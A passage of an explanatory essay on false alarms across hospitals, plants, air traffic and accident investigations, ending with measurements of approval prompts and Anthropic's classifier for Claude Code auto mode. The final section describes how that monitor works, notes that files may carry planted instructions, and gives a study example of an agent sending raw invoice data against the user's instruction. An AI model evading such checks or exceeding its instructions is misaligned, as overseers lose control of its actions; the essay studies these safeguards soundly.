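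Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60 percent of cases. The new version's alerts were more often correct than the old version's at the same detection rate. Between 13 and 26 percent of patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

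The score needed to reach that hit rate was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could perform very differently at the next. The figures also count patients rather than alerts. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and only 2 to 4 percent of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. Wong and colleagues also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Counting these cases as misses would lower the hit rate at the Michigan site from 60 to about 42 percent, although this is a little unfair because a doctor was presumably already seeing many of those patients.

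An alarm that staff can see can affect the outcome it is tested against. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both, making the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In response to criticism that the model varied between sites, an Epic spokesperson quoted by Vaidya in a trade publication cited the 2026 validation and the new version's local tuning. But that validation found large differences between sites. It also measured detection, and detecting sepsis earlier doesn't necessarily help patients live longer.

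### Limits on alarms in process plants

Process plants have gone further than hospitals in limiting how many alarms one person should get. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, first published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association in 1999. Some years earlier, operators at the Milford Haven refinery had faced a flood of alarms before an explosion. Under the guide, an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation is very likely acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The guide's standard for the ten minutes after a major upset is that an operator should be able to cope with up to ten alarms, and more than 100 is excessive.

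The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, sets similar limits. It lists about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which is more than the operator can read and act on. A plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in alarm floods.

Both documents require a justification for each alarm. Engineers and operators go through the alarms one by one and write down what has gone wrong when each one sounds, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it, and how much time there is. Stanton's overheated pump justifies an alarm because the operator can open the valve before the pump is ruined. A signal that a pump has started as ordered belongs in a log, since the operator has nothing to do. If the operator would have only two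 seconds to respond, the plant needs an automatic block. The remaining alarms are prioritized by their consequences and the time available, with only about 5 percent in the highest group.

Plants have often been far outside these limits. *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design* (Izadi and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the following averages from a cross-industry study, converted here to ten-minute periods.

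| | Average alarms per ten minutes | Peak alarms per ten minutes | Alarms standing at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Oil and gas | 6 | 220 | 50 |
| Petrochemicals | 9 | 180 | 100 |
| Power | 8 | 350 | 65 |

These figures are old, and plants that let somebody measure their alarms may not be typical. The peaks are the most worrying, because an operator who gets 220 alarms in ten minutes has less than three seconds for each, and peaks tend to come when something has gone wrong.

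The limits rest mainly on experience and judgement about workload, and they don't account for misses. A manager can meet them by deleting useful alarms, or by hiring a second operator and splitting the same alarms between two people. The written review of each alarm is a better safeguard than the count because someone has to record what would happen without the alarm.

A nurse with two of the San Francisco beds would hear about 26 alarms in 100 minutes, above the maximum manageable rate in ISA-18.2.

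### Air traffic controllers

Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, looked for the cry-wolf effect among controllers who direct aircraft between airports. The controllers' software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. The researchers analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts, and classed 45 percent as false.

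Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or took longer to respond. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

The most likely reason is that controllers are already watching the traffic themselves, whereas a nurse in the corridor cannot see the patient. Controllers also know which instructions they have given the pilots, so they can tell that an aircraft apparently climbing into another's path will level off first. In the chemical plant experiment, students who could check the containers hardly showed a cry-wolf effect either.

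The alerts were also true much more often than most alarms are. Even at the centre with the largest share of false alerts, 42 percent were true, just above the 39 percent at which people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still mostly responded quickly. So the result doesn't contradict the laboratory work, and it gives little reassurance about alarms that are true 1 time in 100. Because the sample began with alerts, it also can't show how often two aircraft came too close without one.

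### What security analysts and nurses say

In computer security, a far smaller share of alerts point to a real problem. At the site cited by Ndichu and colleagues, about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to attacks, so an analyst would have to look at about 10,000 alerts to find one that mattered.

Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The interviews showed that many of the alerts analysts called false positives were correct but non-actionable. The software had detected the behaviour it was meant to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. A more accurate scan detector would not remove these alerts, because the software would also need information about what the administrator was supposed to be doing.

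Interviews can also reveal habits people develop to manage their workload, whereas a log might show that an analyst closed 400 alerts in a minute but not why. Ndichu and colleagues, citing the same research, describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity label, or rely too heavily on the severity score the software assigns. An attacker who knows about these habits can try to trigger only the alerts that nobody reads.

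Self-reports are much weaker measurements. The 99 percent in the title is an impression, and it isn't comparable with the 88.8 percent from intensive care because analysts use "false positive" for two different things. People also can't report attacks they never noticed, so interviews are nearly useless for estimating misses.

Questionnaires about fatigue have a similar weakness. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Exposure may matter less than people think, or the nurses who found the alarms unbearable may have cut their hours or left. The study also compared the questionnaire with the nurses' own ratings of their fatigue from 0 to 100, but both are self-reports. A nurse can feel worn out by alarms and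 still answer them promptly. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, and that evidence is lacking on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Switching off some alarms reduces their number, but to know whether that is an improvement, someone also has to count the abnormalities that people then miss. Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how much a security alert filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, and testing the filter on data from a later period than the data used to build it. Only a small share of the 87 main studies they reviewed came from working security centres.

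#### Changing the default limits

One of the largest reductions came from a heart-monitoring unit in Boston, where Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, report that changing the default settings cut audible alarms by 89 percent. They looked for adverse events from missed alarms and found none, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by half. The study can't show that the new settings caused that fall, because arrests on a single unit are few and there was no comparison group. Still, the results are some evidence that reducing the alarms did not lead to deaths.

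The San Francisco hospital changed its defaults too. It turned the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment, into a silent message. The monitors had given 4,361 of these alarms in the month, 95 percent of them false, and none was associated with an emergency call. Drew and colleagues expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1 percent of the total. The Boston unit had instead raised the same alarm to the highest priority, to make sure that nurses saw it.

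#### Waiting a few seconds

Many disturbances end by themselves, so delaying alarms briefly can prevent many of them. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which lengthening the delay on oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds would have prevented 70 percent of them. The analysis used recorded data and did not examine what happened to patients.

The study's figures show how to choose a delay. One kind of ECG alarm is meant to detect poor blood supply to the heart, which by definition must last at least a minute. In the cardiac unit, 91 percent of the 6,196 such alarms were shorter than that, so a one-minute delay would have little downside. For ventricular tachycardia, a ten-second delay would have removed 85 percent of the true alarms, excluding those from the one patient with the implanted device. A 30-second delay would have removed 93 percent, but no alarm would have sounded for any of the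 12 life-threatening episodes until it had lasted half a minute.

An alarm that clears itself may still have been useful. In a neonatal unit described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67 percent of the lower-priority oxygen alarms cleared without anybody silencing them. The staff realised that they could not tell from the records whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

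#### Removing duplicates

The patient with 15,296 alarms for one persistent rhythm needed perhaps two, one when it began and one when it ended. Drew and colleagues recommended such alarms but did not test them. For the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after the first. This rule removes repetition with little harm if the responder acted on the first alert, but if the responder dismissed it and the patient got worse two hours later, the rule would suppress the second warning.

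Training staff has had smaller effects. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 38.9 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9 percent afterwards. More than half of the alarms were still answered late, or were silenced or ignored without anyone looking for the cause.

#### Ranking cases instead

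A more radical change is to remove the threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Threshold alarms gave its reviewers tens of thousands of alerts daily. On a quiet day, the reviewers could not tell whether all was well or the thresholds were wrong. They gave up on the alerts and went back to looking through charts by hand, guided partly by the news.

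The new system scores each data point by how much it differs from what was expected and lists the most surprising first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the cases no longer seem worth reviewing. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers in a three-month trial worked 54 times as fast as with the earlier method.

That figure comes from comparing ranking with manual search, not with well-set alarms. The earlier method was called an alerting system, but in practice reviewers had fallen back on searching manually. The people who built the system also ran the trial. They say that reviewers using the old method missed important events, especially in small regions, but they give no numbers for these misses.

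Independent evidence supports the idea that higher scores deserve attention first. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used past records to flag unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery, and asked 15 specialists to judge 222 of the alerts. The specialists judged between 25 and 66 percent worth raising, with the highest rate among the strongest outliers. They did not look for errors among the decisions that set off no alert.

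A ranked list still has a threshold, which the reviewer sets each day by deciding when to stop reading. On a busy day, a real outbreak may be just below that point. The advantage is that the threshold always matches the time available, so a reviewer with more time can read further down. But nobody sees the ranking until they open the list, so it suits a review of yesterday's hospital admissions but can't alert staff to a cardiac arrest.

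## Accidents in which the alarm, or its absence, mattered

Hospitals and plants can count their alarms on ordinary days, but those days seldom include the disasters the alarms are for. Accident investigators start from a disaster and work backwards through logs, recordings and wreckage. They can often establish to the second when an alarm sounded or stopped working. It is harder to show that a better alarm would have prevented the harm, because investigators have to infer what would have happened.

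### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, at 13:23, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

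According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, so liquid kept entering a distillation column but could not leave. The excess went through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where refineries burn off waste gas. The drum that catches liquid before the flare overfilled, and liquid ran into a corroded outlet pipe, which broke.

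According to the regulator's full investigation report, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm for all six activities in Stanton's model. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced a similar flood in 1979, when more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the accident.

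To find the fault at Milford Haven, the operators had to compare how much liquid was entering the column with how much was leaving it. The flood of alarms hid the relationship between the two. Each alarm covered only one measurement, and the screens had no overview of the process to help with the comparison.

HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and five seconds per alarm is good evidence for this cautious claim. But fewer alarms would not necessarily have led the operators to the valve. An alarm comparing the valve's indicated position with the intended one would not have sounded, because the indicated position was wrong.

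The summary also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Those attempts weaken the case for blaming the alarms. The 275 alarms came at the end of a five-hour disturbance, and nobody would have needed to read them if a manager had stopped the cracking unit during the morning. An automatic cutoff of the feed when the flare drum was nearly full might also have prevented the explosion, if its level sensor worked.

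### The alarm that stopped before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. About 50 million people lost electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and recorded telephone calls.

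FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, had software that alerted its control room when a line disconnected or a reading crossed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, that software stalled while processing an alarm, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring control rooms, but the alarm software had stopped comparing them with the limits.

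| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | No sign that the operators noticed the alarms stop |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company phones about it at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm or record |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the stalled program moves to a backup | The computer pages the IT staff, not the operators |
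| 14:54 | The backup fails too | The computer pages the IT staff again |
| 15:05 | A tree puts the first major line out of service | Nothing |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it | Nothing, and the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A tree puts a second major line out of service | Puzzled callers report disturbances from 15:35 |
| 15:41 | A tree puts a third major line out of service | An operator tells the IT staff at 15:42 that nothing is updating |
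| 16:05 | An overloaded fourth line disconnects, and the failures begin to spread | The operators know they are in trouble but have not declared an emergency |

The operator's call at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer trouble. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American organisation responsible for grid reliability, gives the delay as more than 90 minutes.

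#### Clues to the failure

The most direct remedy would have been a warning that the alarms had stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's could not do this. Decades earlier, ships had carried radio alarms that rang when the alarm equipment itself broke down.

FirstEnergy had something close to a heartbeat signal, in that its computers automatically paged an IT engineer when remote terminals began to fail at about 14:20, and again when each server went down. The pages worked, but they went to staff responsible for the computers rather than the grid. Investigators found no indication that the IT staff told the control room when they began work on the servers or when they finished.

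A test after the repair would also have exposed the problem. When the IT staff restarted the server at 15:08, its diagnostics correctly showed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was producing nothing. Calling the operators to ask whether they were receiving alarms could have revealed this 34 minutes before they found out for themselves. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's 2003 interim report, lists two missing procedures among the causes: one to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked, and another to test those tools after repairs.

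Paper chart recorders in the control room plotted the load on important lines. When the servers failed, the pens kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. This was evidence of the failure, but the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed it. Computer screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Bainbridge had warned about such gradual, unobvious failures twenty years earlier.

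The telephone calls were the clearest clues. American Electric Power, a neighbouring company that owned part of one of the lines, called again at 15:19 to confirm that that line had disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, American Electric Power treated part of its own evidence as a "fluke". At about 15:35, several callers reported voltage spikes and other disturbances, and a FirstEnergy operator suggested that the problem was somebody else's because "I'm not showing anything".

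The operators trusted a silent alarm over people who had seen the fault, which is reliance in Meyer's sense. Silence is strong evidence that nothing is wrong if the alarm is working, but an operator can be no more confident in the silence than in the alarm itself. FirstEnergy's operators had not checked that the alarm was working. The company told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, so another failure was a realistic possibility.

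#### Whether working alarms would have prevented it

The task force concluded from computer simulations that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected at 16:05 could have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy was supplying about 12,000 megawatts at the time, so it would have had to cut off roughly an eighth of its load. With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first lost line an hour before the fourth one disconnected.

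It is much less certain that they would have used that hour. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand. Its operators could work only a few of the necessary switches remotely and had no simulator training for emergencies. By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet nobody began cutting off customers in the 20 minutes that remained. But the demand they needed to cut was growing quickly, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late.

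The alarms did work in a second control room, at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region. MISO received indications that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its operators missed them. An alarm named a breaker, but clicking on it did not show the details, so the operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. MISO discovered the loss of the first line that evening, when it reviewed its records after the blackout.

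MISO's forecasting tool was also out of action. After it produced an unreliable result at about 12:15, an analyst turned off the schedule that ran it automatically every five minutes so that he could find out why. He corrected the error but went to lunch without remembering to turn the schedule back on, much as someone might forget to restore an alarm after testing it. Colleagues discovered the omission at about 14:40, but other missing data kept the tool from working fully again until 16:04, two minutes before the failures spread.

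The first three major lines to fail did so because trees had grown into the space beneath them. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Cutting back the trees would probably have prevented those failures whether or not the alarms worked. NERC argued that the blackout was caused only by the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not by inanimate events such as the failure of the alarm processor. That is partly a choice about what to call a cause. It directs attention to who should have installed a warning of such a failure, but a person in the control room at 15:05 still needed an alarm and didn't get one.

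### The altitude warning at Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit Nimitz Hill, a few miles short of the runway, while approaching Guam at about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997. According to the FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radio beam that normally guides pilots down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to control the descent by other means, and they descended too early.

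The airport's air traffic radar had software for this situation, called the minimum safe altitude warning. It compares an aircraft's height with the terrain ahead and alerts a controller if the aircraft is too low, so the controller can warn the crew. At Guam it had produced many nuisance alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the system, responded by inhibiting the warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar, according to the full accident report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The warning then worked only in a ring one mile wide at the outer edge, less than 4 percent of the area it had covered, and an aircraft near the airport could not set it off.

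Inside the circle, the FAA had reduced both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate to zero, whereas raising a threshold would have removed only the weakest alarms. An FAA evaluation noted the change in 1995, but nobody restored the warning. The hospital staff in Boston who changed their heart monitors' default settings had at least looked for patients harmed by missed alarms. At an airport, dangerously low approaches are so rare that years without one would have seemed to justify the change.

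The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB listed the inhibited warning as a separate contributing factor, together with the FAA's inadequate management of the system.

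According to the investigators' findings, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the warning would have given the controllers time to alert the crew and the crew time to avoid the accident. In the full report's simulation, which combined the aircraft's recorded path with the warning's original settings, the alert came 64 seconds before impact.

The 64 seconds are well supported, because the computer would have applied a fixed rule to a known flight path. What followed the alert would have depended on people. One controller had to notice it and tell a second controller in the tower, who had to radio the crew. A minute is enough for that if everyone acts promptly. The other crew members were slow to challenge the captain's mistaken idea of his position, and a call from the tower that the aircraft was too low would have contradicted it.

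However, the cockpit had its own automatic voice alerts, which called out the aircraft's height above the ground in the final minute and then warned that it was descending too fast. The first officer proposed abandoning the landing only about six seconds before impact. Since the crew was slow to respond to these alerts, it might also have been slow to respond to another warning.

The simulation also leaves out the controllers' experience with the alarm. If the warning had kept its original settings, they would have heard years of nuisance alerts by that night. They might have answered this alert promptly, as the controllers studied by Wickens and colleagues did, or assumed it was another false alarm. The strongest case against the FAA's decision is therefore that it should have corrected the settings that caused the nuisance alerts. Leaving the old warning on might have saved the aircraft,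 but that is less certain than the 64 seconds suggest.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report on this crash found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres ahead. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

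Even then, the car did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers had found that the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and a car that braked hard for each of them would be dangerous in traffic. So they had added a one-second delay, during which the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. No alert sounded until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software started to slow the car gently. The car was then travelling at about 40 miles per hour and was less than four metres from Herzberg.

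The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the crash. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The investigators found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had put two employees in each test car until the year before the crash, when it reduced this to one.

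The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That judgment is reasonable, but it assumes a kind of attention that experiments on watching give little reason to expect for long. The operator was looking elsewhere, which is closer to complacency about a machine that usually drove well than to a clean example of the vigilance decrement.

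The timings suggest that removing the delay from the alert alone would have achieved little. The operator braked 0.9 seconds after the alert sounded. If it had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact and she had reacted equally fast, she would have begun braking 0.3 seconds before impact. This estimate is uncertain because she had already looked up by the time the alert sounded, so the 0.9 seconds may not measure her response to it. To help a distracted person, the alert would have had to sound several seconds earlier, when the software did not yet predict a collision. Alerting for every uncertain object at that distance would presumably have produced many false alarms, and operators might soon have learned to ignore them.

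Automatic braking would have made more difference than a better alarm. By a rough calculation, hard braking that took full effect 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to under 20. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but it is more specific than the claim that a better alarm would have saved her.

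Uber's delay was a way to reduce false alarms by requiring evidence to persist, just as Marconi's receiver required three dashes. Waiting a few seconds made almost no difference to a ship's crew, but one second was most of the time the car had left. Bainbridge had said that failures unfolding within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. Uber instead relied on a person to respond during that second, without telling her that the software was delaying its response.

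### Hindsight and the missing cases

Investigators write reports like these after a serious or expensive accident. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without a blackout, and trees touch power lines across North America every summer, but no international task force investigated those events. Even if every blackout report described a failed alarm, we would not know from the reports how often a failed alarm leads to a blackout.

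The evidence about alarm floods has the same problem. Milford Haven had 275 alarms in 11 minutes, but the peaks in the cross-industry figures that Izadi and colleagues reproduced were of a similar size. If such peaks are just as common in disturbances that end harmlessly, the flood does not distinguish the plant that exploded from the others. To find out how much floods matter, researchers would have to compare disturbances of similar severity with and without a flood, including those that operators brought under control.

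Knowing the outcome also changes which information seems important. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told did, and they also changed their view of which facts were relevant. Accident reports have the same effect on readers. The disconnection at 14:27 stands out in the blackout timeline because the same line failed for good at 15:41. At 14:27, the line went out and came back successfully, on a warm afternoon when the grid was still within its limits.

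This does not excuse the operators for dismissing several calls in a row. The first call was weak evidence, but by 15:35 people at several places were reporting trouble. A fair way to judge responders is to ask what someone with only the information available at each moment would have done, and the recorded calls let us do that unusually well here. The same test for Milford Haven would mean showing operators all 275 alarms at the speed they arrived, without mentioning the valve.

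Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook how often a missing alarm might have sounded needlessly. After a crash, a designer knows where the aircraft was and which hill it hit, and can easily design a warning that would have sounded beforehand. But the same warning would also have to operate during every safe landing at that airport. Accident reports seldom include how often a proposed alarm would have sounded on other days, although engineers could often estimate this by running the new rule on old records.

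Successful alarms leave much less evidence than failed ones. If a controller sees an altitude alert and tells a crew to climb over a hill, the aircraft lands a few minutes later and the episode may be recorded only in a log. Even then, nobody can be sure the alert prevented a crash, since the crew might have noticed the hill themselves. Accident files therefore contain many alarms that failed and few that worked, and the proportion would be much the same whether alarms prevented one accident in ten or nine in ten.

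## Measurements of approval prompts and automatic checks on AI agents

Accident investigators rarely find out how often an alarm prevented a disaster. Companies that run AI agents can count this more easily, because their computers can log every action an agent proposes and what happened to it. An agent that writes software issues commands to do things like list files, edit one, run a test or delete a temporary folder. Nearly all such commands are harmless, but occasionally one would erase somebody's work or publish a password.

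Approval prompts and automatic checks are two common ways to stop AI agents from taking dangerous actions. With approval prompts, the agent pauses before an action, and the user allows or refuses it. With an automatic check, a classifier examines each action and blocks some of them. Some products combine several methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it requires the user to act as a watcher and supervise it actively.

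An approval prompt works like an alarm with its threshold set at zero. It appears before every action of certain kinds, safe or dangerous, so the share of prompts that precede a dangerous action equals the base rate of danger among those actions. Whether a dangerous action runs then depends entirely on the person who answers the prompt.

### A block first and an alarm second

Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an automatic alternative. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, and by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in it on every plan.

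In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a language model. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. An action is blocked only when both stages reject it, much like an alarm that sounds only when two detectors trigger. But the two stages receive the same input and nearly the same instructions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

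The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. Without the results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it is trying to cancel. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

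After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. Claude Code alerts the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. It then returns to approval prompts, or stops if the agent is running unattended. Blocking automatically before alerting anyone fits Bainbridge's advice to let the machine stop a process when stopping is simple and cheap, since after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to try again.

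### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares people with the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

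They refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

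Using the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the hit rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a person is less useful as a second detector than one would expect from the 13.6 percent.

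Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier, which would still have been 72 percentage points if everyone had done as well as the fresh testers.

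Fresh watchers in laboratory experiments missed 15 to 33 percent of signals, while fresh testers here missed 83 percent. The testers may have stopped reading because every earlier prompt had been harmless, as the low-prevalence effect suggests. Some may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative.

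The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who wants to finish a task has little reason to refuse a command that wipes a disposable test environment. A programmer with unpublished work on the disk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make auto mode the default. It does not say how many different commands it used or how it chose them, and the classifier would have had an advantage if they closely matched its written rules. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed to the 11 percent of commands that the classifier let through and asked for more independent confirmation. He also reproduced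 the caption of Anthropic's chart, which describes the participants as "paid developers", whereas the article describes them as professional testers. This matters because someone who doesn't write software can't be expected to recognise every destructive command.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. This false-alarm rate is the most important missing number, because a tester who refused every prompt would have caught all the dangerous commands but got no work done. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

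### How often people refuse safe requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of error by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and, some steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

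Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
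| The same facts, with the consequence put together in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

More information made people more willing to refuse in general, but it also helped them tell safe requests from unsafe ones, since hits rose much more than false alarms. It is less certain that the single statement helped more than the log. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

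Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers had a hit rate of 45 percent, more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. This may be partly because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to keep reading, and because reviewing was their only task. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habit may become the dominant risk when violations are rare, and recommend studies that vary how common violations are.

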